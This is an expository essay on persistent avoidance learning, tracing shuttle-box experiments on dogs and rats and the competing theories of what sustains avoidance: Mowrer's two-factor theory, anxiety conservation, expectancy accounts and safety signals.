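# Avoidance that continues after conditioned fear has faded

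## The shuttle-box experiments and the problem they raised

In avoidance learning, an animal or person learns to perform a response that prevents an expected harm, or to withhold one that causes harm. Much of this behavior is useful. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, give the example of people who stay out of a building after a major earthquake. Avoidance is also a central feature of several mental disorders. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder avoid possible contamination, and people with social phobia refuse to attend gatherings that pose little threat. Psychologists began to study avoidance in the laboratory in the late 1930s to understand uncontrollable fear and anxiety. The topic had fallen out of favor by the mid-1980s, according to *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2017), but has since revived.

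One of the oldest findings in this field is that animals trained to avoid an electric shock may keep responding long after the experimenter has switched the shock off, even when they no longer seem much afraid of the signal that used to precede it. Psychologists still disagree about whether the fear has gone and, if it has, what sustains the response.

### Escape, active avoidance and passive avoidance

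Richard Solomon, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, did much of the early work. His *Punishment*, the text of a 1963 address, explains the basic terms with a rat in a six-foot runway that has a start box at one end, a goal box at the other and a floor that can carry a current. If the shock begins when the start-box gate opens and lasts until the rat reaches the goal box, the rat quickly learns to run. This is escape, because running ends a shock that has already started. If the shock begins five seconds after the gate opens, the rat usually learns to run early enough to miss it altogether, which is active avoidance. Solomon's example of passive avoidance starts with a hungry rat that runs to the goal box for food. The experimenter removes the food and electrifies both the alley and the goal box, and the rat soon stops running and stays in the start box.

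Active avoidance training thus requires a specific response, whereas in passive avoidance training the rat can do anything that keeps it out of the alley. Solomon stressed that both kinds of training succeed when the animal receives no shocks where it used to receive several. But Krypotos and colleagues report that diazepam, a common anti-anxiety drug, impairs passive avoidance and leaves escape intact, so a finding about one of these behaviors need not hold for another. The classic cases of persistence involve active avoidance.

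### Solomon and Wynne's dogs

Researchers usually study active avoidance in a shuttle box, a chamber with two compartments separated by a barrier or a small opening. The floor on either side can deliver a shock. Each trial begins with a warning signal, such as a tone or a change in lighting. If the animal crosses to the other compartment within a set time, the signal stops and no shock comes. Otherwise the shock starts, and crossing turns it off. On early trials the animal crosses to escape the shock, and on later trials it crosses in time to avoid it.

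In the common two-way version, the animal must cross back on the next trial into the compartment it has just left. This makes the task harder, because the animal is reluctant to enter a place where shock has occurred. *Genomes and phenomes of a population of outbred rats and its progenitors* describes the task as a conflict between passive and active avoidance. That project used compartments 25 centimeters square, a ten-second signal of tone and light, a foot shock of 0.7 milliamperes, and 40 trials in one session. The apparatus is still in ordinary use. *Behavioral Phenotyping of WAG/Rij Rat Model of Absence Epilepsy*, from 2025, has a similar protocol with a five-second tone and 50 trials.

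Solomon and his colleague Lyman Wynne reported the best-known shuttle-box experiment in *Traumatic Avoidance Learning* (1953). They trained 30 dogs. On each trial, the light above the dog's compartment went out and a gate over the barrier rose. The dog then had ten seconds to jump the barrier before an intense shock came through the floor. At first the dogs jumped only after the shock began. The typical dog first avoided the shock on trial 5 and received its last shock on trial 12. A dog that matched both figures received at most eleven shocks.

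After that last shock, the dogs kept jumping, and their response times kept shortening, to about 1.8 seconds. They improved even though they were no longer being shocked, and the procedure did not require such speed, since a jump at nine seconds prevented the shock as completely as a jump at two.

Solomon and Wynne also observed that most of the dogs looked less upset once they avoided the shock reliably, though several stayed agitated. The idea that avoidance can outlast fear draws heavily on this observation, which is weak evidence by itself because it rests on observers' impressions and does not hold for every dog. It is also ambiguous, since a dog that leaves within two seconds may look calm because the signal has stopped frightening it or because the signal never lasts long enough for the fear to show.

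### Why the response ought to fade

According to the law of effect, rewarding outcomes strengthen the responses they follow, and modern theories of reinforcement build on this principle. When a rat presses a lever for food, each pellet strengthens the pressing, and the pressing declines when the pellets stop. A dog that avoids the shock in the shuttle box gets no such reward, and it no longer experiences the shock that trained the response. *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?* points out that an individual that has successfully avoided harm no longer receives any explicit reinforcement, so reinforcement theory predicts that the behavior should rapidly extinguish.

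The absence of shock cannot by itself be the reward for jumping, because shock is absent nearly all the time. This is the core of what *Safety out of control* calls the "problem of avoidance". A dog asleep in its kennel also receives no shock, yet it does not sleep more often as a result. Something has to make the absence of shock rewarding after a jump in particular. Krypotos and colleagues also note that behaviorists, who dominated psychology at the time, would not explain behavior by an event that had not happened.

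Treating the jump as a conditioned reflex does not explain its persistence either. Vladimir Bekhterev, a Russian contemporary of Pavlov, trained dogs to lift a leg at a signal for shock, and early psychologists took the movement for a conditioned reflex like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. But Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, whereas an avoidance response prevents the shock. If the jump were a reflex to the signal, each successful avoidance should weaken it, because the signal then occurs without the shock, and this is the procedure that extinguishes a conditioned reflex. Two-factor theory holds that the signal first comes to evoke fear and that escape from this fear then reinforces the response. This provides a reward for jumping, but only as long as the signal still evokes fear.

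A dog that always jumps in time has the same experience whether the shock generator is on or off, so it never gets evidence that jumping has become pointless. This explains why nothing corrects the response, but not what maintains it or why the dogs became faster.

The persistence also has limits. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes an experiment in which rodents first received unavoidable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then opened the way to the other side and switched off the shocks at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials the animals crossed faster and faster, although crossing never prevented anything. They kept crossing for many more trials, but by trial 270 they were staying put past the time when the shock used to arrive. Avoidance without shock can therefore fade, at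 least in rodents, but its initial strengthening and slow decline still need explaining.

### How researchers measure fear

Researchers infer conditioned fear from several signs. In animals, the most common are freezing, in which the animal stays still, and changes in heart rate. In people, researchers measure skin conductance, which rises with sweating, and the strength of the startle reflex. They also ask people to rate their fear or how strongly they expect a shock.

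Most of these measures of fear are hard to use while an animal is avoiding. An animal cannot freeze and jump at once, and jumping changes the heart rate. The rat study with the 25-centimeter compartments dealt with this by scoring freezing only in the pauses between the first few trials, before the first avoidance response. According to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, most experiments on human fear conditioning record bodily reactions or ratings in situations where no avoidance response is available. Measures of fear and avoidance may therefore come from different people in different circumstances, and a gap between them then means little. Some recent work takes both measures from the same animals. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, for example, reports freezing, rearing and interrupted lever pressing alongside avoidance.

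Much of the older evidence depends on conditioned suppression, a measure based on interrupted lever pressing. William Estes and B. F. Skinner devised the procedure in 1941, and Blackman describes it in *Conditioned Suppression and the Effects of Classical Conditioning on Operant Behavior*. Rats pressed a lever for occasional food. Once their pressing was steady, a three-minute tone sounded from time to time and ended in a shock that they could neither avoid nor escape. The shock did not depend on the lever, so a rat gained nothing by pausing and risked losing food. Even so, the rats pressed at only about a third of their normal rate while the tone was on. The procedure is especially useful for studying avoidance because an experimenter can take the warning signal from the shuttle box and present it while the animal works for food somewhere else, where it has no barrier to jump.

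The usual score is the suppression ratio, B/(A + B), where A is the number of responses in a period just before the signal and B is the number in an equal period during it. If a rat presses 60 times in the three minutes before a tone and 20 times during the three-minute tone, the ratio is 20/(60 + 20), or 0.25. A signal with no effect gives 0.50, and one that stops the pressing altogether gives 0, so lower ratios mean more fear. Kamin, in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, found a median ratio of 0.02 in rats after 16 pairings of a noise with shock. Readers of the older papers need to check which formula was used. Blackman points out that some laboratories divided the rate during the signal by the rate before it. On that scale, the rat in the example scores 0.33 and a signal with no effect scores 1.0.

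The ratio closely follows the size of the threat. Blackman cites experiments in which suppression grew with the intensity of the shock, and a 1968 experiment in which Robert Rescorla varied how well a tone predicted shock. When shocks came only during the tone, with a probability of 0.10, 0.20 or 0.40, the ratios were roughly 0.20, 0.10 and 0. When shocks were just as likely without the tone, the ratio stayed near 0.50. But the ratio also depends on what the animal loses by stopping. In another experiment Blackman reviews, rats reduced their pressing only as far as they could without missing more than about a tenth of the available food.

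Hurwitz and Davis (1983), in *The description and analysis of conditioned suppression*, raised a more basic complaint, that a change in the ratio is hard to interpret when pressing changes both before and during the signal. (They write the formula with the two letters exchanged.) In their 12 rats, pressing fell before the tone as well as during it. A rat so disturbed that it hardly presses at any time can score 0.50, the same as a rat with no fear of the signal. Equal changes in the ratio can also reflect very different changes in behavior. For a rat that makes 30 presses a minute before the signal, a rise in the ratio from 0.2 to 0.3 takes about 5 more presses a minute during the signal, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 takes 150. Hurwitz and Davis concluded that the ratios may allow researchers to do little more than rank cases. If a ratio climbed from 0.05 to 0.25 over the course of avoidance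 training, researchers could fairly say that fear had weakened, but not by how much, and 0.25 would still show a good deal of suppression.

### Three claims about fear and avoidance

Discussions of persistent avoidance often run together three claims that call for different experiments.

The most modest claim is that fear falls during training while avoidance stays strong. Researchers can test this by comparing an animal's fear of the warning signal with its avoidance at several stages of training. Most of Solomon and Wynne's dogs came to look calmer, which is some evidence for the claim. But fear could still drive the response after it has fallen, since a practiced jump may need very little of it.

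The claim that avoidance survives the removal of fear is bolder. To test it, a researcher has to remove the fear with a separate treatment, confirm with an independent measure that it has gone, and then give the animal the chance to respond. Solomon's dogs later showed remarkable persistence through trials without shock, but such persistence does not establish the claim unless someone has also shown that the signal no longer frightened them.

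The remaining claim is that avoidance no longer depends on the value of its outcome, which is the idea behind calling avoidance a habit. This could be true whether or not fear is present. A cook who uses oven gloves isn't afraid of the hot tray, but doesn't use them when the tray is cold, so the avoidance still depends entirely on the harm it prevents. A rat might still be afraid of a tone but cross the box by routine, regardless of how the shock would now feel. Experimenters can test for habit by making the outcome less bad and seeing whether the response declines. It sometimes does. *Safety out of control* cites evidence that rats avoided less after experimenters had paired the shock with morphine.

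A single manipulation can bear on more than one of these claims. *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* describes experiments in which people learned to prevent a shock and the researchers then openly deactivated it, to find out whether responding still depended on the outcome. Deactivating the shock removes the reason to respond, and it may well remove the fear too. If a person keeps responding, that is evidence that the response doesn't depend on the outcome, but researchers can't tell whether the person was still afraid unless they also measured fear at the time.

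## The view that fear still drives the response

The oldest explanation of persistent avoidance is that the fear has not gone away. On this view, a dog that looks calm as it jumps the barrier is still afraid of the signal, or would be if it stayed another second or two, and it keeps jumping to escape that fear. The dog therefore learns the response and continues it for the same reason. Defenders of this view have to explain why the fear does not extinguish once the shocks stop, and they have proposed several answers.

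### Mowrer's two factors

The theory comes from the American psychologist Orval Mowrer. In *A stimulus-response analysis of anxiety and its role as a reinforcing agent* (1939), he treated anxiety as something that could reinforce behavior, and by 1947 he had developed the idea into two-factor theory.

In the shuttle box, the first factor is Pavlovian conditioning, which requires only that the signal and the shock occur together. After a few pairings, the signal alone frightens the dog, so the dog has something to escape from before the shock arrives. The second factor is negative reinforcement, in which removing something unpleasant strengthens a response. When the dog jumps, the signal stops and the dog's fear drops, and this relief rewards the jump.

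This answered the behaviorists' objection, because the dog escapes from a signal that is present. Krypotos and colleagues explain that Mowrer regarded the missing shock as a by-product of that escape. They add that the idea came in large part from the apparatus of the time, in which the avoidance response nearly always turned off the signal or took the animal away from it.

Mowrer extended the account to passive avoidance. In a passage that Solomon quotes, he argued that the two kinds of avoidance differ only in where the frightening stimuli come from. In active avoidance they come from outside the animal, such as a light or a tone. In passive avoidance the animal produces them through its own behavior. For example, when a rat has been shocked for running down an alley, the sight of the alley and the feel of its first steps become frightening because they have preceded the shock. Stopping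 ends those sensations and so brings relief.

There is good evidence that ending the signal matters. Wyrwicka (1980), in *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior*, cites a 1942 study in which Mowrer and Lamoreaux found that animals learned avoidance more easily when the response ended the signal as well as preventing the shock. Ending the signal should have made no difference if only preventing the shock mattered.

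Elżbieta Fonberg published a more striking result with dogs in 1960. After the dogs had learned to avoid, Fonberg stopped turning off the signal when they responded and left it on until a dog had gone ten seconds without repeating the response. Avoidance disappeared completely in four sessions (46 trials). Wyrwicka reports that a Georgian researcher, Bregadze, had independently obtained the same effect and considers this the most effective way of extinguishing avoidance.

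Two-factor theory explains this well, because a response that no longer ends the signal no longer brings relief. But the procedure also exposed the dogs to the signal for much longer without shock, so it may have extinguished their fear as well as removing the relief. Stefan Soltysik, who used the same method, thought both happened in turn. In his account, the continuing signal at first acts as a punishment for the response and suppresses it. Once the dog has stopped responding, the response no longer protects its fear from ordinary extinction.

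Fear may even produce some avoidance with no reward at all. In an experiment by Krypotos and colleagues, people saw pictures of two geometrical objects, one always followed by a shock and the other never. The researchers then removed the shock electrodes and had participants make symbolic movements toward or away from the pictures in a reaction-time task. People were faster to avoid the object that had signaled shock and approach the other than to do the reverse, although their responses neither removed the pictures nor prevented anything. This suggests that a frightening signal creates a tendency to withdraw before any relief has reinforced withdrawal, which supports the general case for fear as a motive, although Mowrer's theory does not depend on it.

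### The prediction that got the theory into trouble

If conditioned fear drives the response, turning off the shock should be enough to end it. The fear should extinguish, and the response should fade later, as jumping brings less and less relief.

Other conditioned responses fade quickly when the shock or food no longer follows the signal. According to Wyrwicka, a dog that has learned to lift its leg at a signal for an unavoidable shock stops within a few sessions once the shocks end, and conditioned salivation disappears within several trials without food.

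In 1953, Solomon, Leon Kamin and Wynne reported on their attempts to stop dogs from jumping. Leaving the shock off had almost no effect, and the dogs went on jumping for hundreds of trials, usually within a couple of seconds of the signal. They then tried two harsher methods. In one, they put a sheet of glass above the barrier on some trials, so that the dog had to stay with the signal and could find out that no shock came. In the other, they electrified the compartment the dog jumped into, so that jumping now led to a shock instead of preventing one.

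Neither the glass barrier nor punishment worked reliably by itself. According to Wyrwicka, the dogs stopped trying to jump while the barrier was in place but jumped again when it was not. This effect is weaker than it sounds, because the dogs may have learned only that the glass was solid. Punishing the jump failed with most of the dogs, and some of them jumped faster. Combining the two methods was much more successful than using either alone.

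The failure of punishment is easier to explain if fear drives the response. A dog that lands on an electrified floor has a new reason to fear the apparatus, and fear in this apparatus makes it jump. Solomon later wrote that, in general, punishing an avoidance response with the same shock that established it strengthens the response at first, and that the response may or may not weaken afterward.

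A 1961 experiment by J. M. Carlsmith, which Solomon also describes, shows that the kind of punishment matters. Carlsmith trained some rats to run to avoid shock and others to run to avoid a loud horn. During extinction, he punished some of the rats for running with the stimulus they had been avoiding and others with the unfamiliar one. The rats that received the unfamiliar punishment stopped running sooner. Either punishment should discourage running, but only the original one should also renew the fear that started it. However, the original punishment also makes extinction resemble training, so a rat may keep running simply because it cannot tell that anything has changed.

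Krypotos and colleagues present the 1953 experiment as one of the first signs that avoidance does not need fear. The dogs kept jumping after many presentations of the signal without shock, which normally reduce fear. This argument assumes that the presentations did reduce the dogs' fear, but Solomon, Kamin and Wynne did not separately measure how much the signal still frightened them. In the ordinary extinction condition, the dogs also controlled how long each presentation lasted. A dog that jumped after two seconds on each of two hundred trials would have had only very short exposures to the signal, which may be a poor way to extinguish fear.

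### Anxiety conservation and partial irreversibility

Solomon and Wynne made this defense explicit in 1954. They kept Mowrer's two factors and added two principles to explain why the fear lasts.

According to the principle of anxiety conservation, a fast avoidance response preserves the fear of the signal. Fear takes a moment to develop after the signal begins, and the bodily changes that accompany it take longer than a well-practiced jump. If the dog jumps before the fear has developed, it does not experience the fear in the absence of shock, so the fear does not extinguish. Wyrwicka summarizes a similar idea from the Polish physiologist Jerzy Konorski, who thought the avoidance response keeps the animal from associating the signal with the relief that follows, so the signal stays as frightening as training made it.

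The theory has to explain why a dog keeps jumping even when it jumps before it is afraid. Such jumps bring no relief, so they go unrewarded and should become slower. Suppose, for illustration, that fear takes three seconds to develop and the dog has been jumping at two. Over a run of trials, its jumps slow to two and a half seconds, then three, then four. On the four-second trial, the dog becomes afraid before it jumps. When it jumps, the signal stops, the fear subsides, and the relief strengthens jumping again. The dog jumps quickly for the next several trials, then starts to slow again.

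The theory thus predicts an irregular cycle in which slow responses bring back fear, and fear makes the responses fast again. Solomon and Wynne thought their records showed this cycle, because a dog that had been unusually slow on one trial often seemed upset afterward and jumped quickly on the next few. The steady improvement in the dogs' average times is harder to explain. If relief from fear is the only reward, a dog that already jumps before the fear begins gains nothing by jumping sooner, so response times should hover around that point.

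Solomon described a rougher cycle in rats that Harold Schlosberg trained in the 1930s to avoid shock by flexing a paw. Every successful avoidance weakened the response. After several more shocks it came back for a few trials, then weakened again, and the rats never avoided more than 30 percent of the shocks. The response returned only after renewed shock, whereas in Solomon and Wynne's cycle stored fear alone is supposed to restore it. Solomon attributed the difference to the type of response. A paw flexion is a fast reflex to shock, and he argued that consequences do little to strengthen such reflexes. Running and jumping are slower and more variable, and relief can shape them.

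Conservation can only delay the end of avoidance, because on each slow trial the dog feels some fear without being shocked. If, for example, each full exposure to the signal removed 5 percent of the remaining fear, 200 full exposures would leave 0.95²⁰⁰ of the original, which is practically nothing. A dog that was slow enough to become afraid on only one trial in 20 would have ten exposures in 200 trials, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of its fear would remain. That dog could easily keep jumping for 200 trials, but after 2,000 it would have less than 1 percent of its fear left.

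Solomon and Wynne proposed a principle of partial irreversibility, which holds that very intense fear conditioning never disappears completely, whatever the animal later experiences. In the example, the fear would stop falling at some level above zero, and if that level were enough to motivate a jump, the cycle could continue indefinitely.

They based the principle on the work of W. Horsley Gantt, an American student of Pavlov. Wyrwicka reports that Gantt's dogs continued to show a conditioned heart reaction to the signal for months and even years after he stopped the shocks. Because this was Pavlovian conditioning, the dogs could not cut the signal short by responding, so conservation cannot explain why the reaction lasted. Soltysik and Kowalska later recorded dogs' heart rates during avoidance itself. Unfamiliar sounds had no significant effect, but the dogs' hearts sped up at a sound that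 had preceded shock, slowed as soon as the dogs responded and the sound stopped, and sped up the next time it came on. This pattern is what one would expect from fear and relief under two-factor theory, although a dog's heart may also speed up because the dog is about to move.

A lasting reaction to the signal does not necessarily sustain avoidance. Wyrwicka also cites a study by Halas and Beardsley in which cats' neurons kept reacting to the signal after the cats had stopped avoiding. Some trace of the conditioning had survived, but it was too weak, or of the wrong kind, to produce avoidance.

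The principle also depends on how intense the conditioning was, and the evidence on this is mixed. Wyrwicka reports that avoidance trained with strong shock a few seconds after the signal could last for months, while avoidance trained with weak shock and a long delay disappeared after several trials. This fits partial irreversibility, but it would also fit almost any theory in which stronger training has longer-lasting effects. Solomon seems to have expected less permanence in some cases. In the 1963 address, he imagined a rat that receives a brief, intense shock for pressing a lever, and predicted that its fear would follow the ordinary laws of extinction and it would soon press again. Unless researchers can say in advance which conditioning is intense enough to be irreversible, they are likely to identify it by the persistence it is supposed to explain.

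### Warning signals in series

Outside the laboratory, danger often follows a series of warnings. A person who is afraid of dogs may turn back at the park gate and never hear the barking or see the animal. The American psychologists Thomas Stampfl and Donald Levis argued that such a series could preserve fear far longer than a single warning could.

Suppose a rat hears a tone, sees a flashing light and then hears a buzzer, for six seconds each, before receiving a shock. Once it has learned to avoid the shock, it responds during the tone, and the light and buzzer no longer occur. After the experimenter turns off the shock, the rat still hears the tone, so its fear of the tone gradually extinguishes. It responds more and more slowly until the light comes on. Because the rat has rarely seen the light since training, it still fears it almost as much as before, and it responds at once. The tone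 has now been followed by something frightening, so the rat fears the tone again. The same thing can happen later with the buzzer. The rat's fear of the later signals persists because its quick responses usually prevent them from occurring.

The argument extends anxiety conservation from the later seconds of one signal to the later members of a series, which makes it easier to test than the original version. An experimenter cannot easily test whether a dog fears the fifth second of a light that it always leaves after two, but can present the buzzer separately and observe how the dog responds. In 1979, Levis and Boyd reported results from rats that supported conservation. Serial signals made avoidance more persistent, and the rats still feared the parts of the sequence that they had avoided.

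The finding shows that fear of the light can survive a long run of successful avoidance. Testing only the tone would miss this fear, because a rat that shows little fear of the tone may still fear the light that follows it. However, the stored fear does not necessarily cause each response, since the rat may respond to the tone hundreds of times before it sees the light again.

Malloy and Levis (1988) and Williams and Levis (1991) looked for the same persistence in people. Volunteers learned a response that prevented shock, and they kept making it after the experimenters stopped all shocks. These results countered a common complaint that people in laboratories give up avoidance too quickly for it to resemble a phobia. They are less decisive about the motive, because a volunteer who cannot know that the shocks have ended, and who can press a button with almost no effort, has a sensible reason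 to keep pressing even without being afraid. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show whether people respond out of stored fear or because they expect pressing to keep them safe.

### The McAllisters' defense

Wallace and Dorothy McAllister, who studied fear in rats for several decades, defended the theory differently, arguing that its critics had underestimated how much fear an animal can have and how many things it can fear. A rat that receives shocks in a box comes to fear the box as well as the signal. A test that presents the signal in another apparatus, and finds that it barely interrupts lever pressing, doesn't measure the rat's fear of the original box's walls, smell and grid floor. The fear that drives crossing may be the sum of fear of the signal and fear of the place, so fear of the signal could fall a long way before the total was too small to make the rat cross.

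The McAllisters also relied on experiments in which relief was the only available reward. They first paired a signal with shocks that the rat could neither avoid nor escape. They then stopped the shocks permanently and let the rat jump a hurdle to get away from the signal and the place where it had been shocked. Rats learned to jump and could continue for a long time. This is important evidence for Mowrer's second factor, because the jumping began after the last shock and so could not be a habit learned by escaping shock. Its persistence also suggests that conditioned fear can last much longer than critics supposed when they argued that it must have extinguished.

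Defenders can also reply from the theory itself that the animal learns fear and the response separately, so both have to extinguish. Solomon made this point about rats that have learned to huddle in a corner to escape shock. Before such a rat returns to the lever, its fear must weaken and its huddling must extinguish. An animal that has lost its fear might therefore keep responding for some time because the response was reinforced in the past, as a rat keeps pressing a lever for a while after the food runs out. A few jumps by a dog that no longer feels fear would not contradict Mowrer's theory, but hundreds of fast ones would.

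### What could refute the theory

Some well-known objections concern how avoidance begins, so they do not settle whether fear still drives it. Krypotos and colleagues point out that an animal may not survive its first meeting with a predator, which leaves little opportunity to learn from pain and relief, and that people learn avoidance by watching others or being told of a danger. Mowrer's account of learning is incomplete in these cases. But a child who has only heard that dogs bite may still fear them, and that fear could be why the child stays away.

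A more relevant objection comes from exposure therapy, in which a patient repeatedly faces a feared situation. If relief from fear reinforces escape, patients who leave the situation while their fear is high should become more inclined to escape in future, so therapists have often kept them there until the fear subsides. But Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which patients improved about equally whether they stopped while their fear was high or low. This counts against a simple version of the theory, although measuring later avoidance would test it more directly, since patients may learn other things from exposure that outweigh the effect of leaving early.

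In the 1950s, Murray Sidman studied unsignaled avoidance by giving rats shocks at fixed intervals with no warning signal. The rats learned to respond in time to avoid the shocks. Under Mowrer's original theory, the rats had nothing to fear and escape from. Defenders of the theory replied that the passage of time, or sensations from the rat's own body, could serve as warning signals. This is reasonable, because animals can time intervals. But an experimenter cannot remove the passage of time to see whether the response disappears, and if defenders may propose any unobserved signal, no experiment that omits a warning signal can count against the theory.

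The same problem arises if defenders of this view say the remaining fear is too small to measure. A low score on a fear test never shows that fear is zero. But if the only evidence for that fear is that the animal still responds, no result could refute the theory, and "fear" means only whatever causes the response.

An experiment could make it harder to attribute continued avoidance to hidden fear. Researchers would expose the animal to the apparatus and every warning signal, including each one in a series, and prevent it from responding until its fear of all of them had time to extinguish. They would then test for fear in the avoidance box itself, using a measure that had already detected slight fear in other animals. They would also need to show that fear this slight is too weak to make an untrained animal learn a new response for relief. If the treated animals still avoided quickly, and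 for many more trials than a response normally survives without reward, a defender could appeal to hidden fear only by claiming that it maintained the old response despite being too weak to reinforce a new one.

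## The view that the response is kept up by an expectation of safety

Several theories hold that persistent avoidance still depends on its consequences, but that the animal need not feel much fear when it responds. Similarly, people who lock the front door at night are seldom afraid while they turn the key. They expect the lock to keep burglars out, and locking up takes little effort. The theories differ over which consequence matters: the absence of an expected shock, a signal of safety, or a lower rate of shock.

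### Seligman and Johnston's cognitive theory

In 1973, the American psychologists Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed that a trained animal acts on two expectations and a preference. For a dog in the shuttle box, the argument runs as follows:

1. The dog prefers no shock to shock.
2. It expects no shock if it jumps.
3. It expects a shock if it stays.
4. It therefore jumps.
5. Each jump confirms what it expects from jumping and leaves untested what it expects from staying.
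6. On the next trial, it has the same reason to jump.

The dog learned from its few early shocks what happens when it stays, and every later trial gives it more evidence that jumping works. This added evidence may be why Solomon and Wynne's dogs kept getting faster after their last shock. It does not explain why they jumped so much earlier than necessary, although a dog that cannot tell exactly when the shock is due has reason to leave some time to spare.

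Krypotos and colleagues explain that the theory also has an emotional part. The signal comes to evoke fear through Pavlovian conditioning, as in Mowrer's theory, but this fear does not have to drive the response. Once the dog reliably avoids the shock, the signal is no longer followed by it, so the fear can extinguish. The dog keeps jumping because it still expects a shock if it stays. The theory therefore predicts low fear during successful avoidance.

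If the shocks stop for good, a dog that jumps on every trial should keep jumping indefinitely. It can learn that staying is safe only by failing to jump, and each failure should weaken its expectation that staying brings a shock. The theory does not explain why a dog that always jumps in time would ever fail to, though tiredness or ordinary variation might be enough. The rodents that had stopped crossing by trial 270 fit the theory if they had already learned from occasional late crossings that no shock was coming.

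Response prevention should work faster, because it forces the animal to find out what happens when it stays. Krypotos and colleagues cite experiments by Baum in which avoidance declined after this treatment. Solomon's glass barrier was less effective, perhaps because the dogs learned only that staying was safe while the glass was there.

The dogs' reaction to punishment is harder to explain. If a dog expects a shock whether it jumps or stays, its preference for avoiding shock gives it no reason to jump, yet most of the dogs kept jumping. A defender of the expectancy theory can appeal to renewed fear, as two-factor theory does, but the expectancy theory was supposed to explain continued avoidance without fear.

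Krypotos and colleagues add that the theory treats all avoidance responses as equivalent, even though some are much easier to learn than others. Rats learn to avoid shock by running in a wheel much faster than by rearing up in it, although both prevent the shock equally well. Seligman and Johnston could accept that an animal's natural defenses affect how quickly it learns a response and still maintain that expectations keep the response going afterward.

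### Lovibond's expectancy account

The psychologist Peter Lovibond objected that Seligman and Johnston had not said how fear and expectation are related. If ordinary extinction has removed the fear of the signal, their theory does not explain why the fear returns when an experimenter blocks the response. Lovibond extended the theory by proposing that the expectation of harm produces fear.

Suppose a person thinks that a shock is 90 percent likely after the warning signal if they do nothing, and 2 percent likely if they press a button. As long as they can press, their fear should match the 2 percent. Their reason for pressing is the difference of 88 percentage points, which stays just as large when they feel calm. If the experimenter takes the button away, the chance they expect rises to 90 percent, and their fear should return.

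Even a weak expectation can support an easy response. For a person who dislikes the shock as much as the effort of 200 presses, pressing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of shock by more than half a percentage point. Someone could therefore think the shock very unlikely, feel almost no fear, and still have good reason to press every time.

Jan De Houwer and colleagues found that people hold such paired expectations. In their experiment, which Krypotos and colleagues describe, a shock always followed each of two signals. Participants then learned to prevent it by pressing one key during the first signal and a different key during the second. In a final test without shocks, they rated a shock as more likely when they could not make the response than when they could. The difference remained even though pressing one of the keys had led to a shock in some trials. These ratings show what people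 expected, but not that the expectation caused them to press.

Evidence from animals also fits Lovibond's account. In a typical experiment, rodents freeze early in training and stop freezing as they learn to avoid. Their freezing can return abruptly if the experimenter blocks the avoidance response, as Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*.

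The hidden-fear view also predicts this return of fear, because it holds that a dog forced to stay with the signal will become afraid. The two views differ on when this should happen. According to anxiety conservation, fear needs time to develop, so an animal prevented from responding should become afraid only after the point when it usually responds. According to Lovibond, a person who can see that the button is missing should become afraid as soon as the signal starts.

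Krypotos and colleagues explain that Lovibond's account treats all conditioning as explicit, reasoned knowledge of what follows what. This makes it easy to explain why people avoid things they have only heard about. The account also predicts that people who are told and believe that the shock generator is off should lose their fear and stop responding without further trials.

The account's reliance on explicit knowledge is also its main difficulty. Such knowledge is hard to attribute to a rat, and some people keep avoiding things that they say are harmless. A defender can answer that a rat may have simpler expectations that also sustain avoidance, and that what people say in a therapist's office may differ from what they expect when a dog is running toward them. Researchers can test the second answer only if they ask people what they expect at the moment they have to choose whether to avoid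 something.

### Safety signals

According to safety-signal theory, the reward for avoidance is something that happens right after the response. In the 1930s, Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller observed that when a dog made an avoidance response of its own accord, its conditioned defensive reaction to the warning signal subsided. *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance* (Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues, 2014) describes the theory that Konorski built on this observation. The dog has learned to expect a shock, but none follows when it responds. The sensations that accompany the response, such as the feel of the movement, therefore come to predict safety. These sensations inhibit the dog's fear, which rewards the response.

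In Mowrer's theory the reward comes from ending the warning signal, while in Konorski's it comes from what the response produces. Konorski's theory can therefore explain why animals can learn avoidance even when the warning signal continues after they respond, which Krypotos and colleagues consider evidence against Mowrer's theory. It also explains why rats learn bar pressing faster when it gives them access to a safe place than when it only prevents the shock.

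In 1965, Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo showed that a safety signal can suppress avoidance. Their dogs jumped a barrier when they heard a tone that had accompanied shock, but were less likely to jump when they heard one that had accompanied its absence. In later experiments, Rescorla found that a stimulus produced by the avoidance response itself came to inhibit avoidance, and that dogs would respond more to produce a signal for the absence of shock.

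*Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024) describes a rat experiment that gives especially clear evidence that safety signals act as rewards. The rats learned to turn a wheel to avoid shock and separately learned that a tone meant no shock. They turned faster than control rats when the tone followed only fast turning, and slowed down more than the controls when it followed only slow turning. The tone could not have had both effects simply by calming or exciting the rats.

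Fernando and colleagues gave seven rats a choice between two levers. Pressing either one prevented shock for the same length of time, but only one also produced a five-second sound that the rats had learned to associate with safety. The rats generally preferred that lever. When the experimenters moved the sound to the other lever, the rats pressed that one more, although the difference was not statistically reliable. In a later one-hour test without shocks, they still pressed more on the lever that produced the sound. Since both levers gave equal protection, an expectation of avoiding shock cannot explain the preference.

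When the experimenters removed the sound altogether, the rats made fewer avoidance presses. They also pressed more often during the five seconds after each response, when pressing had no effect. The sound had both rewarded avoidance and suppressed it during the safe period, as Konorski's theory predicts.

One possible objection is that every response produces some sensation, so a defender of the theory can always find a safety signal. Experimenters can avoid this problem by adding a sound or light that they control. A more serious objection is that the theory still seems to need fear. Fernando and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which rats did not learn a new response to produce a safety signal, although other rats learned one to produce a signal that had accompanied sugar pellets. They suggest that a safety signal is rewarding only where the animal has something to fear. On their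 account, fear inhibits a separate reward system, and the safety signal lifts that inhibition by reducing the fear.

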